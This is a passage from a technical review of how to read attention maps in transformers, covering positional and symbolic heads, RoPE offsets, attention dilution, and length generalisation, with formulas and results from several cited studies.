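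Each step of addition uses one digit from each number, so the attention map should show two parallel lines. Duan and colleagues found that some heads followed the first number and others the second. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes the combined pattern of three heads as a double staircase with steps three tokens wide, and *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) also reports a staircase. The double staircase looks similar for 5, 10 and 15 digits, but the models had trained on each of those lengths, so the similarity is not evidence of length generalisation.

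### What averages, maxima and chosen examples hide

An average over inputs can make a precise head look unfocused. Suppose a head always puts all its weight on the largest number in a list of ten. If that number is equally likely to be anywhere, the average map gives every position 0.1, exactly like a head that ignores its input. Vig and Belinkov measured what the average loses. Their attention variability adds up how far each input's weights lie from the average and divides by twice the total weight:

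$$V=\frac{\sum_x\sum_{i,j}|a_{i,j}(x)-\bar a_{i,j}|}{2\sum_x\sum_{i,j}a_{i,j}(x)}$$

The head that finds the largest number scores 0.9, while the head that ignores its input scores 0.

Other researchers combine heads by taking the largest weight in each cell. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) did this for string reversal in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, with eight heads per layer, and compared lengths 40 and 150. The method makes it easy to see whether any head attends to the right place, but not whether the same head does so throughout. If one head handled positions 1 to 20 and another handled 21 to 40, the combined map would show the same unbroken line as a single head that reverses the whole string. The rows of the combined map also no longer add up to one, so entropy and peak height lose their usual meaning.

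Displaying a few heads avoids these problems, but the researchers choose which heads to show. Duan and colleagues show one head for adding one and two heads for addition, all from the last layer. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) shows "some attention patterns" from models with 48 heads. Such figures show that a pattern exists, but not how many other heads have it or how many heads the researchers searched to find it. Scoring every head, as Vig and Belinkov do for GPT-2, gives both numbers.

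### Position or content

An attention map often doesn't show whether position or content drives the attention. In the string k b k b k b, attending two places back and attending to the previous copy of the same letter produce the same map. Vig and Belinkov found a similar coincidence in English text. The GPT-2 head whose attention best matched grammatical relations between words was also the least variable head, with a variability of 0.004. It simply attended to the previous token, which was grammatically linked to the current one 42% of the time in their texts.

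Training data can also leave open whether a model attends by position or by content. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed a one-layer attention model on a task that uses both kinds of information. The solution with the lowest training loss attended by position when there were few training examples and by content when there were more.

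A more direct test is to swap two tokens and see whether the attention moves with them. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head positional on a given input if its scores depend only on where the keys are, and symbolic if they depend only on which tokens the keys are. To measure this, let $(w_i,w_j)$ be the attention weights at positions $i$ and $j$, and $(w_i',w_j')$ the weights at the same positions after the swap. The two scores are

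$$s_{\text{pos}}=\sum_{\text{swaps}}\alpha\,\cos\!\big((w_i',w_j'),(w_i,w_j)\big)$$

$$s_{\text{sym}}=\sum_{\text{swaps}}\alpha\,\cos\!\big((w_i',w_j'),(w_j,w_i)\big)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two pairs have the same proportions. The factors $\alpha$ add up to one and favour swaps between keys with very different weights.

If the two positions have weights 0.7 and 0.1 both before and after the swap, the positional score is 1 and the symbolic score is 0.28. If the weights move with the tokens, the positional score is 0.28 and the symbolic score is 1. If both weights are 0.4 before and after, both scores are 1. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can be fully positional and fully symbolic at once only if its attention is uniform, as in this last case. The variance of the attention scores cannot exceed the sum of two average squared changes, one from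 moving the tokens past fixed positions and one from moving the positions past fixed tokens. If both changes are zero, all the attention scores must be equal.

They applied the test to Gemma 2, a small Google language model, using a list of 256 people and their favourite colours followed by a question about one person. Heads in early layers were mostly positional and heads in late layers mostly symbolic. The balance shifted as the person in the question moved down the list, so the labels describe how a head behaves on a particular input rather than a permanent property of the head.

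The behaviour also depended on RoPE's frequencies. RoPE splits the query and key vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. Fast rotations change the score noticeably from one token to the next, while slow ones barely affect it. In Gemma 2, positional behaviour was associated with fairly fast rotations and symbolic behaviour with slow ones. Similarly, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) describes two purely positional heads in the older Gemma 7B that rely mostly on the fastest rotations. The head that attends to the previous token is in the first layer and the one that attends to the current token is in the last, so depth doesn't reliably indicate whether a head is positional.

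Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, needs no inputs at all. For a head with query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, Bento's measure $\rho$ compares how much the rotation $R(\Delta)$ changes their product with the size of the unrotated product:

$$\rho=\text{average over }\Delta=1,2,4,8,\dots\text{ of }\;\frac{\lVert W_Q^\top (R(\Delta)-I)\,W_K\rVert^2}{\lVert W_Q^\top W_K\rVert^2}$$

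If $\rho$ is zero, the head's scores cannot depend on position at any of the sampled distances, whatever the input. A high value only means that the head could use position. Bento tested the measure on induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. In four language models, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 30% of heads with the lowest $\rho$. The measure can therefore narrow the search for heads that match content, but finding a positional head still requires running the model.

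### The number and letter tasks

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) used the swap test to track two small transformers through training. Each used RoPE and had 12 layers, with one head per layer so that a layer's computation could not be split between heads. The two tasks have the same structure but require different information.

In the number task, each number is how many places to step back, and the model follows the steps until it reaches a letter. In the sequence p k m r 3 1 4 2, the final 2 leads to the 1, which leads to the 3, which leads to the answer, k. In the letter task, every token is a pair, and its second letter is the first letter of the next pair to visit. In a4 c2 f7 dc hf bd, the last pair leads to dc and then to c2. Each training set had 432,000 sequences of 17 tokens, with equal numbers requiring one, two, three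 and four steps.

At the start of training, every head had high positional and symbolic scores, which indicates uniform attention. Accuracy peaked only after the heads had become pure, meaning one score had settled high and the other low. The number task needed both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task needed only symbolic ones. The number model learned one-step problems first, then two-, three- and four-step problems as more positional heads emerged. The letter model learned all four lengths at nearly the same time, when the last symbolic head it needed appeared in the final layer.

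The attention maps of the trained models suggest how they find the answer. In the number task, a position that holds a number attends that many places back and copies the token there if it is a letter. In the example above, the 3 first copies k. In the next layer, the 1 copies k from one place back, and in the layer after that, the final 2 copies it from two places back. Symbolic heads then carry the answer unchanged through the remaining layers. In the letter task, each pair instead finds and copies the pair whose first letter matches.

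A cell in an attention map can be bright and in the right place even when no useful information is passing through it. In a four-step example, the last token already attended to the correct place in layers 1 and 2, but the answer had not yet arrived there, and the model copied it only in layer 3.

### Discrepancy and longer inputs

Urrutia and colleagues built a simple version of each mechanism, with one RoPE rotation of angle $\theta$ per token, to predict how the two would perform on longer inputs. They define the discrepancy as the largest gap between the highest and second-highest attention scores over all inputs of length $n$. When the discrepancy is near zero, the head's scores barely distinguish the right key from a wrong one, even before the softmax spreads attention over more keys.

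In the positional version, all keys are the same vector. If the query asks for the token $s$ places back, a key at offset $\Delta$ gets the score $\cos((\Delta-s)\theta)$, which peaks at $\Delta=s$. The trouble is that rotations repeat. With $\theta=0.8$, a key eight places from the right one has turned a further 6.4 radians, just over a full circle, and scores 0.993 against the right key's 1. The longer the input, the closer some wrong key comes to a complete number of turns, and the discrepancy is at most

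$$\min\left(1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right)$$

The symbolic version spaces the letters evenly around the circle, so with 8 letters, neighbours are $\omega=2\pi/8$ apart. Position only disturbs this arrangement, and the bound is $1-\cos(\omega-n\theta)$. If the rotation is slow (small $\theta$), the bound shrinks gradually as length increases, and if $\theta=0$, it is the same at every length.

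Urrutia and colleagues then tested the trained models on longer inputs by adding irrelevant tokens at the beginning, which left the steps needed to reach the answer unchanged. The letter model remained more than 90% accurate up to 850 tokens, 50 times its training length, while the number model barely generalised.

The bounds predict this ranking but not the lengths. For the letter model, Urrutia and colleagues used $\theta=0.0027$, the average rotation in one of its layers. At that value the bound reaches zero at about 291 tokens, far short of 850. The trained models combine many rotations, and a wrong key can compete with the right one only if it comes close to a full turn in all of the important rotations. *A Positional Realizability Theory* finds that, for sine-wave encodings with suitable frequencies, one head can pick out any fixed offset at every length. The number model's failure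 therefore does not show that positional heads must fail on longer inputs. That model was also trained only on 17-token sequences, which left its scores at distances above 16 unconstrained. Each task had only one trained model, so we don't know how much the result depends on the seed.

They also gave one-step versions of the tasks to three commercial language models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The table shows accuracy on the number task, then on the letter task.

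| Length of the list | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87%, 98% | 56%, 95% | 34%, 89% |
| 32 | 45%, 99% | 23%, 96% | 15%, 88% |
| 100 | 8%, 85% | 7%, 66% | 6%, 86% |
| 300 | 6%, 40% | 4%, 50% | 5%, 80% |

The gap is large, but the selection of models favoured the letter task. Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on that task at length 16. They set no such requirement for the number task, which two of the three models could not do reliably even at that length. Longer lists probably also required the models to count further back, which the test with added tokens did not. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it cannot show whether positional heads caused the errors.

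## What fixed, pinned and growing offsets say about longer inputs

Copying a symbol from a fixed distance back is simple enough that researchers can check a reading of the attention map against a proof. Singh and colleagues trained a model with one layer, one head and no network after the attention step on this task. The model reads a string of random symbols from an alphabet of 20 and has to output the symbol $K$ places before the last one. Training strings had 8 to 16 symbols and test strings had up to 48.

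With $K=1$ and eight seeds, the model with learned absolute positions was perfect at trained lengths and about 7% accurate on longer strings, where guessing gives 5%. The RoPE model's accuracy fell much less, to 83% at length 48 (see the first section), and with $K=2$ it was still 100% at that length. For every $K$, seed and length, the RoPE head's average attention peaked exactly $K$ places back.

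### Why a rotary head keeps its offset

A RoPE score depends on position only through the distance between query and key, as the equation in the first section showed. We can picture each rotated pair of numbers as an arrow in a plane. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. If the query moves from position 10 to 42 and the key from 7 to 39, both arrows turn by the same extra amount, so the angle between them and the score stay the same. This property is called offset equivariance. Averaging the scores over random symbols gives a score profile $\phi(\Delta)$, with one value for each distance $\Delta$ back from the query. These values do not depend on the length of the string.

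Offset equivariance holds for any weights, including untrained random ones. A head that gives more attention to offset 5 than to offset 9 at length 16 will also do so at length 48, whether or not 5 is the correct offset. An unchanged peak is therefore weak evidence that a model with RoPE has learned a procedure. It would be stronger evidence in a model with absolute positions, because nothing in that design makes the maps at the two lengths match. The guarantee also weakens in deeper layers, where the incoming vectors may change with input length.

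On a longer string, a distance that was not available in training may still score higher than the right one, or the right key may keep the highest score but lose most of its attention weight. A researcher learns more by checking for these failures than by checking whether the peak has stayed in place.

### Distances that training never included

Strings of 16 symbols contain distances from 0 to 15, and strings of 48 symbols add those from 16 to 47. In the trained RoPE heads, none of the new distances overtook the right one. Singh and colleagues explain this by a large component that all the key vectors share, which they call the carrier. The query vectors contain the same component, turned back by $K$ steps. The score profile is then

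$$\phi(\Delta)=\rho^2\sum_i p_i\cos\big((\Delta-K)\,\theta_i\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the rotation speed of pair $i$, $p_i$ is that pair's share of the carrier and $\rho$ is the carrier's length. At $\Delta=K$ every cosine equals 1, its highest possible value, so no other distance can score higher. Another distance could tie only if all the rotations in use completed whole turns there. With $K=3$, the carrier made up 80% of the keys' squared length and 86% of the queries', against 1.6% for vectors with no common direction.

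In the heads trained with $K=1$, by contrast, the score profile peaks at distance 0, the query's own position, but attention peaks one place back. The key at distance 0 comes from the same symbol as the query, and this match in content lowers the score there. A researcher who computed only the positional part of the score from the weights would wrongly conclude that these heads attend most to the query's own position.

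The carrier also separates these heads from the control without softmax, which has the same equivariance but failed at length 48. The softmax heads scored 0.83 and the control 0.11 on a scale where 1 means the shared parts of queries and keys line up perfectly at the target offset. Singh and colleagues conclude that softmax is essential to the mechanism, and their evidence supports that for this task and training method. However, training on short strings does not directly determine a softmax head's scores at long distances either. The carrier protects the head there, but Singh and colleagues leave open why training produces it. They also cite a proof by Sabbaghi and colleagues that a linear model with relative positions generalises on another task.

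The argument so far assumes exact arithmetic. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a computer rounds the scores. It defines a head's certified range as the greatest length at which the right key still outscores every other key by enough for the rounded softmax to give it all the weight. The range is finite because longer inputs include wrong keys with scores closer to the right key's, as in the number task of the previous section. The table shows how close those scores get for a head that uses only RoPE's fastest rotation, one radian per token, with scores scaled so that the right key gets 1.

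| Distances from the right key | Closest rival | Its shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | 1 place away | 0.46 |
| up to 40 | 25 places away | 0.009 |
| up to 100 | 44 places away | 0.00016 |
| up to 1,000 | 710 places away | 0.000000002 |

In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the last rival's score rounds to the same value as the right key's. Multiplying all the scores by a constant widens the smaller gaps but can't restore one that rounding has removed.

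Jerad and colleagues also trained models with RoPE to recognise simple languages from strings of up to 40 symbols, and recorded the greatest length up to which each model made no mistakes. To recognise strings that end in the letter a, a model only has to look one place back from the end marker. At RoPE's standard speeds, this length averaged 45.5, no better than without positional encoding. The six other settings they tried did better. For strings that start with a, which require information from far back, models without an encoding averaged 470.5 and those with RoPE averaged between 146.9 and 402.9. The measure is strict, and the averages include runs at all three learning rates.

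Larger models can fail much more suddenly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained language models with 345 million parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens. A model with RoPE and ordinary attention found a single planted fact 100% of the time at that length and 0% at 16,000 tokens. Its attention scores depended on distance in the same way at both lengths, but RoPE's slowest rotations had not completed a full turn within the training distances, so the longer text produced angles that had not occurred in training.

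Hu and colleagues then applied YaRN, a method that slows some of the rotations so that longer distances produce angles seen in training. Without retraining, accuracy rose to 99% at 16,000 tokens but was only 44% at 128,000. YaRN also sharpens attention, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the angles. New angles are not always harmful, since the small copying heads also kept working when length 48 produced angles they had not been trained on.

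### How much weight remains

Attention dilution can lower accuracy even when the right key keeps the highest score. To see how fast this happens, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the right key's term. Its weight at length $L$ becomes

$$a(L)=\frac{e^{\phi(K)}}{\sum_{\Delta}e^{\phi(\Delta)}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{\Delta\neq K}e^{\phi(\Delta)-\phi(K)}}=\frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,r}$$

where $r$ is the average of $e^{\phi(\Delta)-\phi(K)}$ over the $L-1$ wrong keys. Each extra token adds a positive term to the denominator, so the weight always falls. If the new, distant keys score about as low on average as the old ones, $r$ stays roughly constant, and $1/a$ grows along a straight line.

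Singh and colleagues fitted such a line to the measured weights. For $K=3$ it is $1/a=1.00+0.0096\,(L-1)$, which gives a weight of 0.87 at length 16 and 0.69 at length 48. If the line continued, the weight would reach one half at about length 105. For $K=1$ the fitted weight is also 0.87 at length 16 but drops to 0.54 at length 48, consistent with the lower accuracy on that task. An output can still be correct at such weights, because the right symbol only has to stand out from a mixture of the others.

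The rate of dilution depends on head size. In single runs with $K=2$, the slope of the fitted line was 0.0171 for vectors of 32 numbers, 0.0070 for 64 and 0.0004 for 128. With 16 numbers, accuracy was 100% at trained lengths and 41% at length 48, despite a strong carrier. Dividing the standard width among four heads reduced the average peak weight at length 48 from 0.69 to 0.30. Wider heads have more rotation speeds to combine, which makes the peak sharper.

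Other relative encodings also keep their offset but have different weaknesses. The ALiBi head was about 97% accurate at $K=1$, but at $K=2$ it still attended one place back and got at most 13% right. An encoding in the style of the T5 language model learns a separate score for each short distance and one shared score for all long distances. It could select either offset, but its accuracy fell from 100% to 44% because all the distant keys got the same score, however far away they were.

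One remedy is to make the scores grow with the input. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, a 2026 paper on searching large collections of documents, traces retrieval failures to dilution and tests a method that multiplies every score by $s\log N$, where $N$ is the number of competing items and $s$ a constant. If the right key leads each of the others by $\mu$ before scaling, each wrong key then contributes $N^{-s\mu}$ to the denominator:

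$$a=\frac{1}{1+(N-1)\,N^{-s\mu}}$$

With $s\mu=1.5$, the weight on the right key rises from 0.81 with 16 keys to 0.88 with 48. If the scores had kept their 16-key values, the weight would have fallen to 0.58. Scaling only helps if the right key already has the highest score.

Hu and colleagues found that concentrated attention is not enough for retrieval. They compared models that all used HoPE, a variant of RoPE that drops the slow rotations, and measured how far attention entropy moved from its value at 8,000 tokens. Two of the models, NSA and HiLS, first select a fixed number of text blocks and attend mainly within them.

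| Model | Change in entropy at 32,000 tokens | Single planted fact found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 1.66 | 75% |
| NSA | 0.22 | 25% |
| HiLS | 0.15 | 100% |

NSA's entropy hardly changed, yet NSA did worse than ordinary attention, whose entropy changed most. As the text grew, NSA's selector gave the top rank to the block containing the fact much less often, so the model concentrated its attention on the wrong text. Anyone measuring how concentrated attention is therefore also needs to check that it falls on the right text.

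### Pinned positions

With learned absolute positions, training never uses the vectors for positions beyond the trained range, as the first section explained. The derivative of the training error with respect to such a vector $p_j$ is exactly zero. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, each training step therefore changes it only by

$$p_j\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,p_j$$

On a much longer string, the last position and the one $K$ places before it both have untrained position vectors. Training has therefore not linked the two by position, and attention stays pinned to a trained position.

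The pinned position depends on training details such as weight decay. With the strongest weight decay, the peak on longer strings averaged position 12.7 over three seeds. The right key for $K=2$ in a string of 16 symbols is at position 13, counting from 0, so the head mostly attended where the answer had been in the longest training strings. Without weight decay, the average was 7.3, with more variation between seeds. Accuracy was between 8% and 10% in both cases, and also with moderate weight decay.

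A researcher can identify pinning by plotting the same weights both by offset and by absolute position, as in the five-token example. Singh and colleagues found that the RoPE head's curves for different lengths overlapped when plotted by offset, while the absolute head's curves overlapped when plotted by position. They repeated the comparison in the two-layer models from the first section. The RoPE head's offset profiles at lengths 16 and 48 coincided. The absolute head's profile at length 48 looked smeared because it averages over all queries, mixing early positions, where the head still works, with later ones, where it fails.

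Pinning is a fault only if the right key moves. If the task is always to output the first symbol, a head that stays on position 1 has the right procedure. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang) tests this by training models on sequences of up to 20 tokens and testing them on sequences of up to 80. The models reused the last trained vector for all later positions. At longer lengths, a one-layer model with learned absolute positions was perfect when the target was the first symbol or a fixed position inside the string, but it did no better than guessing when copying the previous symbol. RoPE models could not even learn to attend to a fixed inner position.

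Models without positional encoding can also become tied to the positions they were trained on. Hu and colleagues trained small networks to recover each token's position from the internal vectors of a HiLS model without an encoding. Within the training length, the networks' error was 47% lower than that of a constant guess, compared with 15% lower for HiLS with HoPE. Networks reading the middle layers stayed accurate to about 16,000 tokens and got worse towards 32,000. Over the same range, the model's accuracy at finding a planted fact fell from 92% to 44%, while HiLS with HoPE stayed at 100%. This suggests that the model relied on position information that did not extend far past the training length, but the fact that a network can recover the position does not prove that the model used it.

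### Offsets that grow with the input

Copying or reversing a whole string requires looking further back as the string gets longer. To predict which encodings can cope, Han and colleagues compute an alignment score, $\alpha_L$, without training a transformer. They take only the positional part of one head's score and fit it to the correct attention pattern at length 20. They then apply the fitted formula at a greater length $L$ and look at the new positions:

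$$\alpha_L=\frac{\text{new positions where the right key has the highest score}}{\text{new positions that have a right key}}$$

The score $\alpha_L$ counts ties as failures. It is 1 for copying the previous symbol with RoPE and 0 for copying a whole string. The score depends on the fitting method as well as the encoding, because many formulas fit the short pattern but extend it differently. Scores from the method Han and colleagues chose had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the accuracy of trained one-layer models, compared with 0.56 for choosing the smallest weights that fit.

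The meaning of a fraction like this depends on the number of positions it covers. When the task is to attend to the first symbol, the score for RoPE falls from 0.80 at length 30 to 0.40 at length 40 and 0.20 at length 60. At each length the fitted head gets eight new positions right, so it works slightly past its training range and no further.

Their main theorem concerns relative encodings. If the score profile has a single highest peak, at offset $c$, then at every position at least $c$ places into the input, the key $c$ places back scores highest and the head attends to it. Such a head can therefore succeed at nearly all new positions only if the task requires the same offset at nearly all of them. The encoding must also be able to produce a peak at that offset while solving the task at the training length. ALiBi cannot do this for any offset above 0, because its score is a straight line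 in the distance and so is highest at one end.

In the copying task, the second half of a sequence repeats the first half. The correct key is 10 places back at length 20 and 30 places back at length 60. A head whose attention peaks 10 places back therefore attends to the correct key at length 20 but not at length 60.

Such a head cannot reverse a sequence, even at the training length. In a sequence of 20 tokens numbered from 0, the query at position 18 must attend to the key 17 places back, so offset 17 must score higher than offset 15. The query at position 17 must attend to the key 15 places back, and offset 17 is also available there, so offset 15 must score higher than offset 17. A fixed score profile cannot meet both requirements.

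The theorem depends on the highest peak. A profile that keeps rising with distance selects the most distant key, the first symbol, at every length. Han and colleagues also constructed a slowly rising sine wave that gives correct copying at a length of 17,665 tokens. Encodings can represent such profiles, but fitting at short lengths did not produce them.

To test the theory, Han and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes with five encodings on seven tasks. With five seeds and five test lengths, this gave 2,625 measurements. The table shows some of the results, with $\alpha_L$ for length 60. Guessing gives about 8%.

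| Encoding and task | $\alpha_L$ | Accuracy, one layer and one head | Accuracy, two layers of four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, five places back | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |
| RoPE, previous symbol | 1.00 | 87% | 85% |
| RoPE, whole string | 0.00 | 10% | 14% |
| Sine waves, three places back | 0.25 | 22% | 11% |
| Learned absolute, first symbol | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned absolute, previous symbol | 0.00 | 8% | 8% |
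| ALiBi, previous symbol | 0.00 | 18% | 100% |
| No encoding, first symbol | 0.00 | 16% | 100% |

In the smallest models, 6 of the 35 combinations of encoding and task reached at least 50% accuracy on longer inputs. All six had an $\alpha_L$ of 1, and the other 29 had an $\alpha_L$ of 0.36 or less. Nearly the same predictions follow from a simple rule of thumb, that a model will succeed when a relative encoding is paired with a fixed offset or an absolute encoding with a fixed position. Among the 15 combinations that the models had learned at the training length, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.90 for $\alpha_L$ and 0.85 for the rule, a difference within the margin of error. Han and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha_L$ does not predict success better than the rule, and present $\alpha_L$ as an explanation of why the rule works.

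They also looked for a case that only $\alpha_L$ would predict correctly, but instead found one that it predicted wrongly. With RoPE's rotations slowed to 3% of their normal speed, $\alpha_L$ was 0 for copying from three places back, yet the trained model was 88% accurate on longer inputs. They could not explain this. Conversely, RoPE had an $\alpha_L$ of 0.80 for attending to the first symbol at length 30, but trained models were only 13% accurate. Trained transformers do not always learn the solution that the fit selects.

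In larger models, a low score no longer predicts failure, as the last two rows of the table show. High scores are still informative, since with four layers, 97% of the cases with $\alpha_L \geq 0.5$ reached at least 70% accuracy.

### Ways round a growing offset

The limit applies to one head that uses only position. A model can avoid it by matching content, which doesn't require knowing the distance to the right key. Suppose a model has to copy k g b r and has written k g so far. One layer stores, at each input position, the symbol before it. The next layer attends to the position whose stored symbol matches g, the last symbol written. That position holds b, the next symbol to copy. These two steps make up the induction head from the previous section.

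In the string k g b g r, b and r both have the record g, so the search cannot distinguish them. Copying strings without repeated symbols is therefore a different problem for a transformer from copying arbitrary strings, although a person might describe both with the same rule. An attention map from a model that copies strings without repeats can show a clean diagonal at every length, even though no positional rule produces it.

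Han and colleagues tested the search itself by training models to output the symbol that followed the previous occurrence of the current one. The positional score $\alpha_L$ is 0 for every encoding. Models with one layer did not learn the task. With two layers, accuracy at length 60 was 84% for the ALiBi model, 43% for the RoPE model, and 26% and 27% for the models with absolute encodings. Looking up the preceding symbol is a fixed-offset step, so matching by content still depends partly on the encoding.

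Another approach is to number the tokens differently. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) analyses position coupling, which gives the same number to tokens that correspond to each other. For reversing a string of five symbols, the input gets the numbers 1 to 5, the separator 0, and the output 5 down to 1. After the first output symbol, the next symbol to copy is always numbered one lower than the current one, so the growing offset becomes fixed.

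Golowich and colleagues prove that a simplified attention head generalises to longer inputs if each output depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens and those tokens are close enough together. Position coupling removes the need for closeness by giving corresponding tokens the same position number. But a person has to work out which tokens correspond before assigning the numbers, so the model's success is little evidence of whether it could discover this itself. In an extension by Golowich and colleagues, the model is trained to predict the numbers. A PRISM cursor also computes its position from the tokens, which let Lee's model follow the input backwards in the reversal task at any length.

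### Conditions for a guarantee

Huang and colleagues, whose version of the RASP-L conjecture appeared in the first section, also limit how a solution can use position if their idealised learner is to generalise. Its position vectors must repeat every $\Delta$ positions, where $\Delta$ is fixed, so it can tell odd positions from even ones, for example, but not position 40 from all others. Any further positional term in the attention score may depend only on the distance between two tokens and must be zero beyond some fixed distance $\tau$. Copying from three places back satisfies this with $\tau=3$, but no fixed $\tau$ is large enough for copying whole strings of any length by position.

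The learner sees inputs up to half the length of its context. They may start anywhere in it, so every position vector takes part in training, unlike in the pinned heads. Training still contains no pairs of tokens more than half a context apart. The learner's measure of complexity therefore includes a penalty on positional scores,

$$\sum_{j}\big(p_1^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,p_j\big)^2$$

summed over all heads, which discourages accidental attention between positions that never occurred together. Huang and colleagues prove that if a solution satisfying both conditions exists, the learner's transformers are correct throughout their context once the context is long enough. Ordinary training has no such explicit penalty, though they argue that the usual random starting weights have a similar effect.

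They also prove that transformers cannot copy arbitrary strings of every length under these conditions. If we cut an input of $2N$ tokens in half, the second half can receive only about $C\log N$ bits of information about the first, where $C$ depends on the transformer but not on $N$. Copying a random string of $N$ binary digits takes $N$ bits, which exceeds $C\log N$ when $N$ is large enough, whatever the value of $C$. For example, a string of 1,000 digits takes 1,000 bits, while the logarithm of 1,000 to base 2 is about 10. In their experiments, models trained on lengths up to 50 could copy strings without repeats at lengths 101 to 150 but failed on strings with repeats. They chose the training settings by accuracy up to length 100, so the results are slightly more favourable than if they had chosen them without testing on inputs longer than those used in training.

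The theorem does not specify how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) derives a sufficient length for one-layer models with rounded attention. Part of the bound grows with $\Delta^7\tau^2$, so doubling the period $\Delta$ multiplies that part by 128, and doubling the distance $\tau$ multiplies it by four. Shorter training inputs may be enough in practice, but the bound suggests that longer periods and distances require longer training inputs.

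Huang and colleagues' result covers models with learned absolute positions or no positional encoding. According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), ALiBi should fit a similar framework because it acts much like an additional local rule, but RoPE is harder to include. Standard RoPE behaves more like a look back over a fixed distance, and Jerad and colleagues show that, because of rounding, such a look back is reliable only up to a certain length.

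## How the readings change during training

Most of the readings so far come from models at the end of training. Researchers can repeat them on checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, as Urrutia and colleagues did for the number and letter tasks. Comparing the readings across checkpoints can show when a pattern formed and whether further training preserved it.

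### Following one reading across checkpoints

A comparison between checkpoints needs the same probe inputs each time, so that any difference comes from the weights. For a model trained to copy up to 40 symbols, the probes might be 200 fixed strings of length 30 and another 200 of length 80. At each checkpoint, the researcher takes the histogram of a chosen cursor, or the attention row of a chosen head, at every output token and measures how far the mode $m$ lies from the correct position $c$:

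$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|m_n-c_n|$$

$N$ is the number of output tokens in all probes of that length. The same graph should also show the accuracy at both lengths and the spread, for example the average probability of the mode.

The spread matters because even a flat histogram has a mode. Before training, a histogram over 80 positions might hold about 0.0125 at each position and 0.0127 at position 31. This makes 31 the mode, but a tiny change in the weights could move the mode anywhere. If modes and correct positions were scattered at random over the 80 positions, $D$ would be about 27. A drop to 20 would mean little while the histogram stayed flat.

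A researcher who picks the head with the clearest map at the end of training will almost always see its map become clearer over training, and will miss any head that had the right pattern at step 5,000 and then lost it. Scoring every head at every checkpoint avoids this. Head 3 in one run has no special relation to head 3 in a run with a different seed, so the researcher has to apply the same selection rule afresh to each run.

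If attention and accuracy both change between checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 5,000, the checkpoints don't show which changed first. The training lengths may also change during training. Lee trained PRISM on lengths up to 5 for 5,000 steps and up to 10 for another 5,000, then, for the reversal task, raised the maximum by 10 every 10,000 steps. A probe of length 30 was therefore longer than any training input at step 15,000, but not at step 25,000.

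### PRISM before and after training

Lee plots PRISM's gates and modes for token copying at the start and end of training. At the start, the gates give incrementing, decrementing and resetting roughly equal probabilities. After training, they give incrementing a high probability and the other two low ones. Lee describes the modes at the start as diffuse and nearly uniform. At the end, the mode of the plotted query cursor matches that of its key cursor at the token to be copied. The model had to learn both cursors on this task, so this match developed during training.

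For the other tasks, Lee's mode plots show only trained models. When the model copies a substring, the query cursor's mode jumps to the symbol where the substring begins and follows the string from there. In reversal, the mode of cursor 23 moves backwards through the input.

Equal gates alone can produce a narrow histogram, which a plot of modes would not reveal. Suppose a cursor starts at position 0, resets with probability 1/2 and otherwise has equal chances of moving forward, moving back and staying still. With $\gamma=2$, the sharpening step keeps about 78% of the cursor's probability at position 0, however many tokens the model reads.

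These plots show only a few selected cursors, out of about 140, at two moments in training. They don't show whether the query cursor or the key cursor settled first, whether copying became accurate before or after the two aligned, or how many of the other cursors aligned.

Lee tested the models every 1,000 steps once the loss had passed a threshold of 0.1, but reports the average of the three best results in the whole run, so the figures don't show how accuracy changed during training. A model whose accuracy at some long length swung between 10% and 95% would get a score near 95%.

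### A staircase that further training damages

In *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), Kruthoff looked at attention at several points as small transformers with RoPE and no causal mask learned to add three-digit numbers. In one-layer models, the staircase that links matching digits appeared suddenly, sometimes at different times in the two heads, and the loss dropped when it appeared. Two-layer models formed the staircase early and learned to add perfectly, which the one-layer models never did.

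To test longer numbers, Kruthoff trained new models on three-digit sums with three zeros in front of each number, as in 000372 + 000415, which left room for six digits. After 500 passes through the training data, the model that Kruthoff describes in detail got only about 20% of six-digit sums right. Yet its attention on those sums already showed a staircase with all six steps, including the three columns that had held only zeros in training. By 1,000 passes, further training had reduced accuracy to 2% and partly destroyed the pattern in those columns. Kruthoff saw similar declines with other seeds and settings and could not explain them.

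The encoding makes the early staircase less surprising. In this format, each digit of the second number is seven places after its partner in the first, in every column. RoPE scores depend on distance, so a head that links partners in the last three columns will tend to link them in the first three as well. But the training data did not reinforce the pattern in the first three columns, because the correct answer there was always 0 and the model could write it without attending to the right digits.

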